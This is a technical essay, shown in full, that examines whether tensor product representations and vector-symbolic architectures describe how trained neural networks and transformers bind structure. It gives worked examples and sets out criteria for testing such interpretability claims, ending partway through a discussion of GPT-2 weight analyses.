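# Testing whether vector-symbolic and tensor-product accounts explain trained neural networks

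## How vectors can carry structure

Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs) and tensor product representations (TPRs) are schemes for storing structured information, such as who did what to whom, in a single vector (an ordered list of numbers). Cognitive scientists designed them by hand from the late 1980s onwards, largely to answer critics who held that neural networks could not handle anything like grammar or logic. Current neural networks handle both, although their designers built in neither scheme. Several researchers claim that the networks learn something similar during training.

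If that is right, fairly simple mathematics describes how a large language model keeps track of structure. But a flexible enough formula will fit many things after the fact, and it is not obvious how to tell whether it explains a network or only redescribes it. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of AI systems, need tests for this.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation that uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed; a large language model has billions of them. The activations are the intermediate results of the calculation, and they vary with the input. A neuron adds up incoming activations, each multiplied by a weight, applies a simple function to the total (a common one turns negative totals into zero), and outputs one number, its own activation. The activations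 of a group of neurons, listed in order, form a vector. When researchers talk about a network's representation of a sentence, they mean such a vector.

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table of weights. From then on, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to this vector instead of replacing the vector.

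A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model scores the tokens so far for relevance, takes an average of vectors computed from them, weighted by those scores, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP works within one position. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights, applies the neurons' simple function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. The stream is 768 numbers wide in the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and several thousand wide in larger models.

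### The binding problem

Everything in the residual stream arrives by addition, so any structure there has to be held in a sum of vectors. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a popular view in interpretability, a network's vectors are sums of directions, one for each concept present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) point out a difficulty with this view in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*: a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If the vector for "cats chase dogs" is the sum of the vectors for *cats*, *chase* and *dogs*, then "dogs chase cats" has the same vector. The same goes for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

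Adding vectors together loses more than their order. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, gives the example of a red circle and a blue triangle. The sum of the vectors for the two colours and the two shapes fits a red triangle and a blue circle just as well, because it loses the information about which colour goes with which shape. Cognitive scientists call the task of keeping such information the binding problem.

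Adding vectors for the labels *subject* and *object* does not help, because *cats* + *subject* + *dogs* + *object* is still the same total for both sentences. A separate vector for every combination would work, with one for cats-as-subject, another for cats-as-object and so on. But 50,000 words in 20 positions would need a million such vectors, and knowing the one for cats-as-subject would not help in finding the one for cats-as-object. For this reason, McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models do this. The alternative is a fixed rule, called a binding operation, that combines the vectors for *cats* and *subject* into a vector for cats-as-subject. VSAs and TPRs differ mainly in which binding operation they use.

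The binding problem is less severe in a transformer, because each token keeps its own stream and attention can retrieve information from any earlier one. It still arises wherever one vector has to represent several things and how they relate to each other. In a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence item by item into a single vector, the problem arises as soon as the second item is read.

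### Tensor product representations

Paul Smolensky's solution was to multiply. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, treats a structure as a set of fillers, which are its elements, each paired with a role, which is the position the element occupies. In "cats chase dogs" the filler *cats* has the role of subject and the filler *dogs* has the role of object. Every filler gets a vector *f* and every role gets a vector *r*. To bind them, one takes the tensor product *f* ⊗ *r*: a grid that holds each number in *f* times each number in *r*. The TPR of the whole structure is the sum of the grids for all its pairs:

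*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …

Two-dimensional vectors can show how this works. Let *cats* be (1, 0), *dogs* (0, 1), *subject* (1, 1) and *object* (1, −1). The example omits the verb, which would only add a third pair. For "cats chase dogs", *cats* ⊗ *subject* is the grid with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and *dogs* ⊗ *object* is the grid with rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Their sum has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). For "dogs chase cats", *dogs* ⊗ *subject* has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and *cats* ⊗ *object* has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). Their sum has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), so the two sentences now have different representations.

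Unbinding recovers the filler, given the role. It uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Each role requires an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. For *subject* this is (½, ½), since ½ + ½ = 1 and ½ − ½ = 0. For *object* it is (½, −½). The dot product of each row of the grid with the unbinding vector gives one number of the filler. In "cats chase dogs", unbinding the subject gives 1 from the row (1, 1) and 0 from the row (1, −1), which makes (1, 0), the vector for *cats*.

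| Sentence | Plain sum of the two nouns | TPR, row by row | Unbinding *subject* | Unbinding *object* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 0) = cats | (0, 1) = dogs |
| dogs chase cats | (1, 1) | (1, −1), (1, 1) | (0, 1) = dogs | (1, 0) = cats |

Smolensky proves that this recovery is exact whenever the role vectors in use are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. To be linearly independent, the vectors for ten roles in use at once must each have at least ten numbers.

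A simpler procedure uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector. In the example it returns (2, 0) for the subject, which is *cats* at double length. This works because the two role vectors are at right angles. If *object* were (1, 0) instead, the grid for "cats chase dogs" would have rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the procedure would return (2, 1), which is two parts *cats* to one part *dogs*. In general, roles with similar vectors get confused. The wrong filler's weight relative to the right one is the cosine of the angle between the two role vectors, times the length of the wrong filler's role vector divided by the length of the right one's.

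The analyst must choose which roles a structure has, because the mathematics does not determine them. A rule for assigning roles is called a role scheme, and Smolensky compares two of them for strings of letters. With positional roles, *aba* is *a* in first place, *b* in second and *a* in third. With neighbour roles, it is *a* between the left edge and *b*, *b* between two *a*'s, and *a* between *b* and the right edge. Neighbour roles give *aaa* and *aaaa* the same representation, because both strings contain the same set of pairs. Positional roles distinguish those two strings, but they make *ab* and *cd* stored together indistinguishable from *ad* and *cb* stored together. A claim that a network uses a TPR is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the roles, and any test of the claim is partly a test of that choice.

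The more familiar method of storing structure in a row of slots is also a kind of TPR. NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, had a separate pool of input units for each of seven letter positions. In Smolensky's terms, this is a TPR whose role vectors each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With other role vectors, the same information spreads over all the units, so no separate group of units holds each position. Smolensky notes that the two arrangements are equivalent in a purely linear network, apart from things like the effect of local damage and what the network can easily learn. They are not equivalent in a network with nonlinear neurons.

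McCoy and colleagues loosen the definition a little further. They take the summed grid, multiply it by a matrix *W* and add a fixed vector *b*, which gives a linearly-transformed TPR:

*W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Their illustration uses pairs of letters with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, so the pair CA is (3, 1). After *W* and *b* have stretched, rotated and shifted the space, nobody could read the letters off the numbers, but the points keep their regular arrangement and a network can easily undo the change. The looser definition is sensible because a trained network is very unlikely to line up its roles with its individual neurons. However, it gives the analyst more quantities to adjust when fitting the formula to a network.

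### Keeping the vectors the same size

Tensor-product representations grow with each binding. Binding a filler of 768 numbers to a role of the same size produces a grid of 589,824 numbers. If that grid then serves as a filler in a larger structure, as a clause does inside a sentence, the next binding produces about 453 million. Vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs) avoid this growth by reducing the product to the length of the input vectors. Gayler introduced the name in 2003 in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, which describes the whole family as descendants of Smolensky's scheme. The other common name, hyperdimensional computing, comes from Kanerva's *Hyperdimensional Computing* (2009). VSAs bind vectors with some form of multiplication, then bundle the bound pairs by adding them, so that the sum stays similar to each pair.

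Plate's binding operation, circular convolution, sums the grid of products along wrapped-around diagonals. For two vectors of three numbers, *c* and *x*, the grid has nine entries, and the result has three numbers, each the sum of three entries. The first is *c*₀*x*₀ + *c*₂*x*₁ + *c*₁*x*₂. Unbinding uses a companion operation, circular correlation, with *c* as the cue, and returns a noisy copy of *x*. Each number of *x* is multiplied by *c*₀² + *c*₁² + *c*₂², which is close to 1 if *c* has length close to 1. The noise comes from many other products, whose signs are random and which mostly cancel. This cancelling depends on the numbers in each vector being random and independent.

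In this notation, with ⊛ for circular convolution, "Mark ate the fish" becomes

*eat* + *agent* ⊛ *mark* + *object* ⊛ *the fish*

The result has no more components than the vector for *mark*, so it can serve as the object of another frame, as in "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". However, circular convolution gives the same result in either order, so when a frame contains another of its own kind, the role "agent of the object" is encoded the same way as "object of the agent". Plate mentions variants that depend on order.

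Gayler's scheme is simpler still, binding two vectors by multiplying them number by number. If the numbers are all +1 or −1, multiplying by the same vector again undoes the binding. For example, binding *cats* = (1, 1, −1, 1) to *subject* = (−1, 1, −1, −1) gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), and multiplying that by *subject* gives *cats* again. The scheme also uses permutation, which shuffles a vector's numbers in a fixed way. Gayler shows that binding and adding alone are not always enough. *Little* × *star* plus *red* × *star* equals (*little* + *red*) × *star*, so a little star and a red star look the same as one little red star. To keep them separate, he binds each object's description to a shuffled copy of itself, which tags everything that belongs to that object.

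Kanerva's binary spatter code (*The Spatter Code*, 1997) uses random strings of 0s and 1s. It binds two strings by writing a 1 wherever they differ, and it bundles several by taking a majority vote at each position. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) notes that this is the same system as the +1 and −1 version of Gayler's, written in different symbols. A related scheme by Gallant and Okaywe (*Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences*, 2013) gives a role a random matrix instead of a vector and binds a filler to it by multiplying the filler by that matrix. Neural networks routinely multiply vectors by matrices, so they could easily bind this way.

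Kleyko and colleagues suggest viewing VSAs in general as TPRs projected into fewer dimensions. Circular convolution sums the TPR's grid along diagonals, and elementwise multiplication keeps only its main diagonal, so the major VSAs are special cases of the linearly transformed TPR. A few hundred numbers cannot preserve everything in a grid of many thousands, so unbinding in a VSA is generally only approximate once several pairs share a vector.

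Suppose a vector holds *a* bound to *b* plus *c* bound to *d*. Unbinding with *a* gives *b* plus noise from the other pair. The standard fix is clean-up, which compares this result with a stored list of all the candidate vectors and takes the nearest. Plate estimates that vectors of 512 numbers can comfortably hold three pairs drawn from 1,024 items, since this takes slightly less than 60 bits of information. Noise grows with the number of pairs, and a longer list offers more chances of a wrong match. Any report that a vector can be decoded this way should therefore give the length of the list, because finding the right vector among ten candidates is much easier than among 50,000.

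### Why the noise stays small

All this relies on the fact that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. If two vectors each have *d* entries, set to +1 or −1 by coin toss, their dot product is a sum of *d* terms that are also +1 or −1 at random. The sum is zero on average and has a typical size of √*d*. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is the dot product divided by *d*, so its spread is about 1/√*d*. This is 0.1 for *d* = 100 and about 0.036 for *d* = 768, the width of the small GPT-2, where some 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.07 and 0.07. For the 10,000-entry vectors that Kanerva (2025) uses as an example in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, the spread is 0.01.

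Gallant and Okaywe use a small example to show what happens with too few dimensions. They add ten-number vectors for *smart* and *girl* and take the dot product of the sum with the vectors for five words. *Smart* and *girl* score 12 each, while three words that are not in the sum score −8, −4 and 4, which are uncomfortably large by comparison. With 1,000 numbers per vector and six words in the sum, a word that is present scores about 1,000 and an absent one about 0, give or take 77 or so, which makes mistakes very unlikely.

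A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other. It has room for far more at nearly right angles, and Kleyko and colleagues explain that their number grows exponentially with the dimension. A VSA can therefore have many more symbols than dimensions. Nearly right angles also make it practical to unbind a TPR using the role vectors themselves. With random role vectors of equal length and 768 numbers, each wrong filler typically comes through at less than 4% of the strength of the right one, and clean-up can remove that interference.

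Two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so a cosine of 0.03 between a model's directions for *subject* and *object* is weak evidence that training has separated the two roles. The activations of a trained network are not random draws, so 1/√*d* is only a rough guide to the cosine that chance would produce.

### From design to discovery

Smolensky proposed the TPR as a tool for building representations. He began the work as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks lacked the means to represent structured thought. A mathematical construction was enough to show that networks could represent it. He also had to answer fellow connectionists who thought the construction was pointless. They might argue that a child learns to represent sentences without being told how, so a network with the right learning rule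 will do the same, and theorists don't need to solve the problem themselves.

One of Smolensky's answers was that the learning methods of 1990 were too weak for networks to learn such representations, which was true then but no longer is. Another answer, which has held up better, was that even if networks did learn them, someone would still have to explain how the representations work. He expected the explanation to need the kind of analysis he had begun, because just observing networks, biological or artificial, had taught researchers little even about much easier tasks. He was not predicting that trained networks would contain TPRs, and he allowed that better representations of language might emerge that were not strictly representations of symbolic structures.

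McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, now make a stronger claim. They hypothesize that standard networks converge on TPRs without being designed to, and they report fitting TPRs to a range of trained networks. In their simplest case, they trained ten copies of a small recurrent network to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. The first half of the network reads the list into one vector, and the second half writes the reversed list from that vector alone. All ten copies correctly reversed every list in a test set of new lists, so the vector must carry both the letters and their positions, which means these networks have solved the binding problem. The test does not show how they solved it, because a row of slots, a fully distributed TPR, one of Plate's convolutions or a learned table with a separate vector for every letter in every position could each produce the same perfect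 score.

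## What the accounts predict and what would count against them

A network that reverses lists perfectly must store the order of the letters somehow, and "it uses a TPR" is an ambiguous answer to the question of how. Researchers may mean any of five things by it:

1. A transformer could implement the scheme if it had the right weights.
2. The network's weights resemble the scheme's operations.
3. The network's representations have the structure that the scheme would give them.
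4. The network's behaviour depends on that structure.
5. The network computes by the scheme's operations, so that it really does bind, bundle and unbind.

These claims need different evidence. Building a transformer by hand to use TPRs shows that transformers can use them, even if no trained transformer does. A trained network's representations might have TPR structure that its later layers don't use. And a network's behaviour can depend on the structure even if the network never multiplies a filler by a role. For example, a network might memorise one vector for each of a few thousand lists of letters, and those vectors might happen to form a perfect TPR. Later layers could unbind letters from them, so the output would depend on the structure, but the network would have got the vectors by looking them up.

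McCoy and colleagues argue only that the structure exists and that behaviour depends on it. They say they are not claiming that networks compute tensor products, and they note that networks usually have no component that does. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a complete feather and leaves others to explain how feathers grow.

The structure can also be present without being learned. One of the networks that McCoy and colleagues train on letter lists is a plain MLP. It looks up ten numbers for the letter in each of six positions, with a padding symbol in the empty ones, joins them into a vector of 60 numbers and multiplies that by a matrix of weights. Each position has its own block of the matrix, so the result is a sum of six terms, each a letter's vector multiplied by the block for its position. This is Gallant and Okaywe's way of binding, and it would be there even if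 the weights were random. The structure is no longer guaranteed once the network sets negative numbers to zero, and McCoy and colleagues analyse the vectors after that step. Even so, a good fit to a network like this is weak evidence about training unless it is clearly better than the fit to an untrained copy.

Good performance on a task is at most weak evidence for any of the five claims. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) make this point about human minds in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* People whose conclusions agree with logic may not be applying rules of logic in their heads. Logic may be the right description of the problem they are solving, while a quite different mechanism solves it approximately. The same applies to a network that reverses lists. Griffiths and colleagues add that researchers need a philosophical account of when one system implements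 another, not just better tools.

### What the formal arguments establish

Part of the case for TPRs and VSAs in transformers rests only on the mathematics of attention. At each position, attention multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores each earlier token by the dot product of the current query with that token's key. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The output is the weighted average of the values.

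Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, study linearised attention, which omits the softmax. In its simplest form, the scores themselves serve as the weights, and attention is the same calculation as unbinding from a TPR. Suppose that one token has the value *cats* = (1, 0) and the key *subject* = (1, 1), and another has the value *dogs* = (0, 1) and the key *object* = (1, −1). The query (½, ½) scores 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so the output is *cats*. Adding the two grids *cats* ⊗ *subject* and *dogs* ⊗ *object* first, and then taking the dot product of each row with the query, also gives *cats*. This second calculation is exactly how one unbinds the subject of "cats chase dogs".

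A linear transformer can keep a single running matrix instead of storing its keys and values separately. For each new token, it adds *value* ⊗ *key* to the matrix, which is the update rule in *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). Schlag and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which one network learns to program the "fast weights" of another by adding such products. Linear transformers therefore compute with the operations of a tensor-product representation (TPR).

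The proof does not extend to standard transformers, which use softmax. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows the equivalence for attention that is unnormalised or linearised. With softmax, the scores of 1 and 0 in the example become weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is a blend of cats and dogs. A query vector ten times as long would produce weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005. Softmax attention can therefore get arbitrarily close to clean retrieval, but it is a different operation, and no grid of fixed size can replace the stored keys and values for every possible query. For standard transformers, the result shows at most that something similar is possible.

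Even for linear transformers, the equivalence holds for any weights, including random ones, so no observation of a trained model could contradict it. It also doesn't specify what the roles represent. A key is whatever vector the network computes for a token, and it could stand for *subject*, for seventh place, or for nothing a person could name. The equivalence's one consequence of any substance is a limit on capacity. Exact unbinding requires linearly independent roles, so a grid made from keys of 64 numbers can keep at most 64 pairs perfectly separate. Schlag and colleagues infer a limit of this kind for linearised attention, and in response they change the update rule so that the network can correct what the grid currently returns for a key instead of only adding to it.

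*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary transformers, as an interpretation rather than a theorem. In this interpretation, keys are the roles that tokens play, values are the fillers, a query is a cue for a role, and the attention weights perform soft unbinding. The residual stream bundles the results by adding them. Dhayalkar expects the match to be best when the keys are nearly perpendicular, attention concentrates on a few tokens and normalisation keeps the vectors' geometry consistent. Real models only partly meet these conditions.

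This mapping has a gap. Attention outputs a weighted sum of values. A key affects how much of its value gets through but adds nothing of its own to the output, so the residual stream receives a filler without its role. In a VSA, the stored vector would contain the two bound together. A transformer could still bind fillers to roles by using several attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side with different weights. If one head always picks out the subject and another the object, and each multiplies what it finds by its own matrix, the sum of their outputs is again matrix binding. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained heads work like this.

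The interpretation is also hard to test as it stands, because Dhayalkar uses it to explain failures as well as successes. Dhayalkar attributes mixed-up variables to poor separation of roles and fillers, swapped roles in a premise and a conclusion to poor encoding of position, and inconsistent answers to related questions to interference between bindings. Every outcome fits the interpretation until somebody measures the bindings separately, rather than inferring their quality from how well the model reasons. Dhayalkar proposes ways to do that, such as testing how well a probe recovers a filler from its role and how fast recovery gets worse as more pairs share a vector, but reports no measurements. If measurements showed that models with clean bindings confuse variables as often as other models, that would count against the interpretation.

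### A transformer built to order

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) build a network to understand in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from an example in its prompt. In one test, the prompt shows B V D E turning into D E V B, and the network has to turn F G H V K L into K L V F G H. The test avoids meaningful text so that prior knowledge of the words cannot help the network.

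They write a program for this task as a set of condition-action rules, each of which reads and sets a few variables, and compile it into the weights of a modified transformer. The transformer has attention but no MLPs, and each position reads from one place at a time instead of averaging over many. In their simulator, the vector at each position has 3,936 numbers, divided into 41 slots of 96, and each slot holds the value of one variable. This is the same simple kind of TPR as NETtalk's row of slots. The network completed all nine listed prompts and scored 100% on 1,000 examples from each of four larger test sets.

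Smolensky and colleagues ask how a network *could* do in-context learning and set aside how trained models do it. They also prove that their type of network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so it can compute anything computable. The proof assumes that a block of five layers can repeat as many times as necessary and that each position can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones. A GPT-style model can do neither in a single pass.

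The framework's universality makes it widely applicable, but also means that no pattern of behaviour could show that a model lies outside it. If a model fails at a task, some program in the framework fails in the same way. A particular program is easier to test. The hand-built network was perfect on the four test sets, while the models that Smolensky and colleagues trained on the task struggled with the three that differed most from their training data. The trained models therefore had not learned a faithful copy of the program.

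The paper also turns the program into hypotheses about trained transformers. For each of 29 rules, Smolensky and colleagues suggest looking for a head, in any layer, whose attention pattern matches the rule's. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so this search would involve 4,176 comparisons, and some heads would probably match a rule fairly well by chance. The researcher therefore needs a null baseline, which is the score a method would reach if the structure it looks for were absent. Here, that is the best match the search would find in a network that had never learned the task.

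They also hypothesize that all the symbols in one phrase have the same value in some subspace of the residual stream (some subset of its directions). As worded, this is too easy to satisfy, because it would hold if every token in the prompt had the same value in some direction. The test also has to require that different phrases have different values.

### What a tensor product representation rules out

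Once the analyst has fixed the roles, a TPR is much more restrictive than these mappings. Suppose that a network encodes lists of letters as a linearly-transformed TPR with left-to-right roles. Write Q₁ for the vector that Q contributes when it comes first, M₂ for M in second place, and so on. The encoding of QMZ is then Q₁ + M₂ + Z₃ + *b*. Subtract the encoding of QS, which is Q₁ + S₂ + *b*, and add the encoding of VS, which is V₁ + S₂ + *b*. Everything to do with Q and S cancels, and what remains is V₁ + M₂ + Z₃ + *b*, the encoding of VMZ:

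TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = TPR(VMZ)

McCoy and colleagues mention this equation to show how constrained TPRs are. Many sensible codes violate it. For instance, a network might store each letter together with the letter before it, so that QMZ is "Q at the start" plus "M after Q" plus "Z after M". The sum would then contain "M after Q" where the encoding of VMZ has "M after V", along with leftover terms involving S. Right-to-left roles also violate the equation, because Q is third from the end in QMZ but second from the end in QS.

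McCoy and colleagues also use bidirectional roles, which give a letter's distance from both ends of the list. These don't have to obey the equation either, as the lists in it differ in length. They do have to obey the version in which all the lists have three letters:

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QSZ) + TPR(VSZ) = TPR(VMZ)

A network that violated the first equation but obeyed the second would rule out left-to-right roles but not bidirectional ones. A network that violated both equations would rule out both kinds of role.

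The constraint is tight, and a nonlinear network need not satisfy it. For lists of one to six letters, 21 bidirectional roles and 26 letters make 546 role-filler pairs. Each encoding has to be the sum of at most six of the 546 pair vectors, plus *b*. McCoy and colleagues fit their formula to 50,000 training lists, and in most of their networks each encoding has 64 numbers, so the formula has to match 3.2 million numbers. Even if every pair vector could take any value, the analyst could adjust only 35,008 numbers. If the account is right, the encodings of 531 well-chosen lists determine the encodings of all the others, out of about 321 million possible lists.

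Trained networks will satisfy the equations only approximately, so any test must specify how much error to tolerate. To judge whether the error is small enough, McCoy and colleagues feed the fitted vector to the rest of the network and check whether the output is still right.

However, the equations test only whether pair vectors add up, not whether each one is the product of a filler vector and a role vector, as a TPR requires. The derivation works just as well if Q₁ is an arbitrary vector, unrelated to Q₂ or M₁. A network with a separate memorised vector for every pair would therefore pass. The fit has a similar limitation. McCoy and colleagues use fillers and roles of 20 numbers each, which leaves 26,604 numbers to adjust, only about a quarter fewer than with free pair vectors. Most of the constraint therefore comes from addition and rather little from binding.

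### When the account becomes empty

All of this depends on different lists sharing the same roles. If each list could have its own role, the formula could reproduce every encoding exactly. For example, the list QMZ could have the role "being in QMZ", with a role vector that has a 1 in a place reserved for that list and zeros elsewhere. If every letter has the same filler vector, the single number 1, then the sum for QMZ's three letters has a 3 in the reserved place and zeros elsewhere. The matrix *W* can turn that sum into any vector, including whatever the network produced for QMZ. Because each list has its own reserved place, *W* can do this for all the lists at once.

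A tensor-product representation (TPR) that gives each list its own role would perfectly fit the encodings of any network, and random numbers as well. It does so even though its formula doesn't distinguish Q from M. It also can't predict the encoding of a new list, because that list would need a new role. The claim that some TPR fits these encodings is therefore empty unless it limits the roles.

Actual role schemes fall between this extreme and the six left-to-right roles. In a neighbour scheme, a letter's role is the two letters around it, which gives 729 roles and 18,954 letter-role pairs for the letter lists. McCoy and colleagues write a scheme with 3,771 roles for a task in which GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, predicts the output of short computer programs. More roles give the formula more freedom to fit, but their comparisons of role schemes show that this does not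 guarantee a better fit.

The analyst's choices also give an account freedom to fit the data, and a parameter count doesn't include this freedom. If left-to-right roles fail, the analyst can try right-to-left roles, then bidirectional ones, then roles specific to the task. Philosophers of science distinguish between prediction, where a theory implies a result that its author did not use in building it, and accommodation, where the author shapes the theory to fit a known result. They disagree about whether the order of events matters in itself. Either way, someone who can keep revising a theory until it fits will probably end up with one that fits, even if it is false.

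How serious this is depends on how many schemes the analyst tries and how well they fit new data. McCoy and colleagues try five schemes on the letter lists, report all of them, and score each on 5,000 lists not used in the fit. Choosing the best of five cannot by itself produce near-perfect accuracy on thousands of new lists. I would worry more about a scheme that someone wrote for one task and adjusted after seeing the results.

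A good fit with rich roles can also exaggerate what the network represents. If a network used only left-to-right roles, bidirectional roles would still fit it perfectly, because the fit could ignore the distance from the end of the list. To find out which information the network represents, one would have to simplify the fitted formula until removing anything more worsened the fit. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave this step for later, because they aim to show that some TPR fits, not to establish which one.

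### Which scheme is it?

A good match from DISCOVER, the fitting method of McCoy and colleagues, also doesn't show which binding operation a network uses. DISCOVER learns *W*, and the major VSAs are all special cases of the linearly-transformed TPR, so it can match a network that uses any of them.

Inspecting the fitted *W* wouldn't identify the binding scheme, because many different sets of numbers give the same encodings. For example, one can double every filler vector and halve *W*, or rotate all the role vectors and change *W* to undo the rotation. No fit that allows linear transformations could distinguish Plate's circular convolution from Gayler's elementwise multiplication, because the Fourier transform, a linear change of coordinates, turns the first into the second (with complex numbers).

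McCoy and colleagues do not regard this breadth as a problem, because they are committed to the claim the whole family shares, that networks bind fillers to roles by multiplication and combine the pairs by addition. On this reading, breadth is a strength because a single experiment can rule out many accounts. If no linearly transformed TPR with a given set of roles fits a network, then no major VSA with those roles does either.

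But the family also includes a case that its defenders want to exclude. If each filler and each role has its own vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the grid for a pair also has a single 1, in a cell that belongs to that pair alone, and *W* can assign any vector to that cell. This is the table with a separate vector for every pair, which McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models use. They recognise that a good fit alone cannot exclude it, so they also test the formula on pairs left out of the fit.

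Members of the family also predict different errors. Plain circular convolution does not distinguish some nested roles that a full TPR with independent roles keeps separate. A VSA's vector also gets noisier with every pair it holds, while a full TPR can hold as many pairs as it has independent roles and return each filler exactly. The claim that "the network uses some VSA" does not predict any of these behaviors. This vagueness does little harm if the claim is about the structure of representations, but it leaves out most of what we would want to know about how the network computes.

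### Criteria for the evidence

Fitted vectors can closely match a network's actual vectors and still lack information the network needs. For example, the network might encode one crucial letter in small differences that hardly affect the average error. Feeding the fitted vectors to the rest of the network checks for this problem. But this test replaces the whole vector at once, so it cannot show that the network uses the parts in the way the formula describes. Testing that requires changing a single role-filler pair and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

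Even an accurate prediction may not favour tensor-product representations (TPRs) over other accounts. A formula that fits a separate vector to each role-filler pair, and assumes only that these vectors add, also predicts what happens when an experimenter swaps one familiar pair for another. TPRs therefore have to be compared with rivals that have about as many adjustable parameters and are fitted to the same data.

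| Criterion | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The analyst fixes the roles in advance | Roles that someone revised or multiplied until the formula fitted |
| The fit beats a null baseline | Scores that an untrained network or a long enough search would also produce |
| The formula predicts held-out cases | With new lists, memorised lists; with new role-filler pairs, a separate vector for every pair |
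| The fitted vectors can substitute for the network's own | A close match that omits something the later layers need |
| The formula predicts the effect of edits | Structure that is present but that the network ignores |
| The formula beats rivals of equal flexibility | Success that comes from addition or from sheer number of parameters |
| The account specifies how the network computes the structure | A correct description of the finished vectors that someone mistakes for an account of how they arise |

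## Matching a network's weights after the fact

The weights of a trained model are fixed, so researchers can look for bundling and binding in them without running the model on any text. Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues did this with the smallest version of GPT-2 in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024), a workshop poster at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. They conclude that GPT-2 learns mechanisms similar to those of VSAs.

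The evidence for VSA-like weights comes largely from one short paper on GPT-2 small, which is old and tiny by current standards. Nobody appears to have repeated the search on a newer model. Dhayalkar's later interpretation of attention contains no measurements. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) cites the GPT-2 study but instead trains an encoder to translate a language model's activations into VSA vectors.

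### Heads that bind and neurons that test

Knittel and colleagues use the kind of binding that Gallant and Okaywe proposed, in which each role is a matrix. If *c* and *d* are the vectors for two concepts and *M* is the matrix for the first position, the sum *Mc* + *d* can mark *c* as the first of the pair. The sum is similar to *Mc* and to *d* but not to *c*, and multiplying it by the inverse of *M* gives *c* plus noise. In their account, an attention head computes values by unbinding vectors from the residual stream, bundles them by taking a weighted average, and binds the result again with its output matrix before adding it to the stream.

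A GPT-2 attention head can't reversibly bind everything in the residual stream, because its value matrix reduces 768 numbers to 64 and no inverse can restore what is lost. It could still bind concepts whose vectors lie within the 64 dimensions it reads, so the binding account covers at most a small part of the stream for any one head.

In this account, the MLP neurons carry out Boolean tests on the concepts in the stream. Suppose that *bring* and *relation* have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and that a neuron's input weights are their sum. The dot product of those weights with the stream is 0 if the stream contains neither word, 1 if it contains one of them and 2 if it contains both. Subtracting 0.5 from this total makes the neuron fire when at least one word is present (a logical OR), while subtracting 1.5 makes it fire only when both are (an AND). If the weights are *bring* − *relation*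 instead, subtracting 0.5 makes the neuron fire for *bring* without *relation*. The neuron's output weights then add a new vector representing the result to the stream.

Almost any neuron fits this description loosely, because every neuron of this type compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The claim is informative only if a neuron's weights are sums of a modest number of recognisable vectors. Most of the paper's experiments test for such sums.

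### A check that random weights would pass

Knittel and colleagues first checked whether GPT-2's vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, as bundling and binding require. They multiplied the word embedding table, the attention matrices and the MLP output matrices by their own transposes, which gives the dot product of every pair of vectors in a matrix. The results all had large values on the diagonal, which holds each vector's dot product with itself, and small values elsewhere.

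GPT-2 started from random weights, and random vectors of this length are nearly perpendicular, so the model would have passed this check before training.

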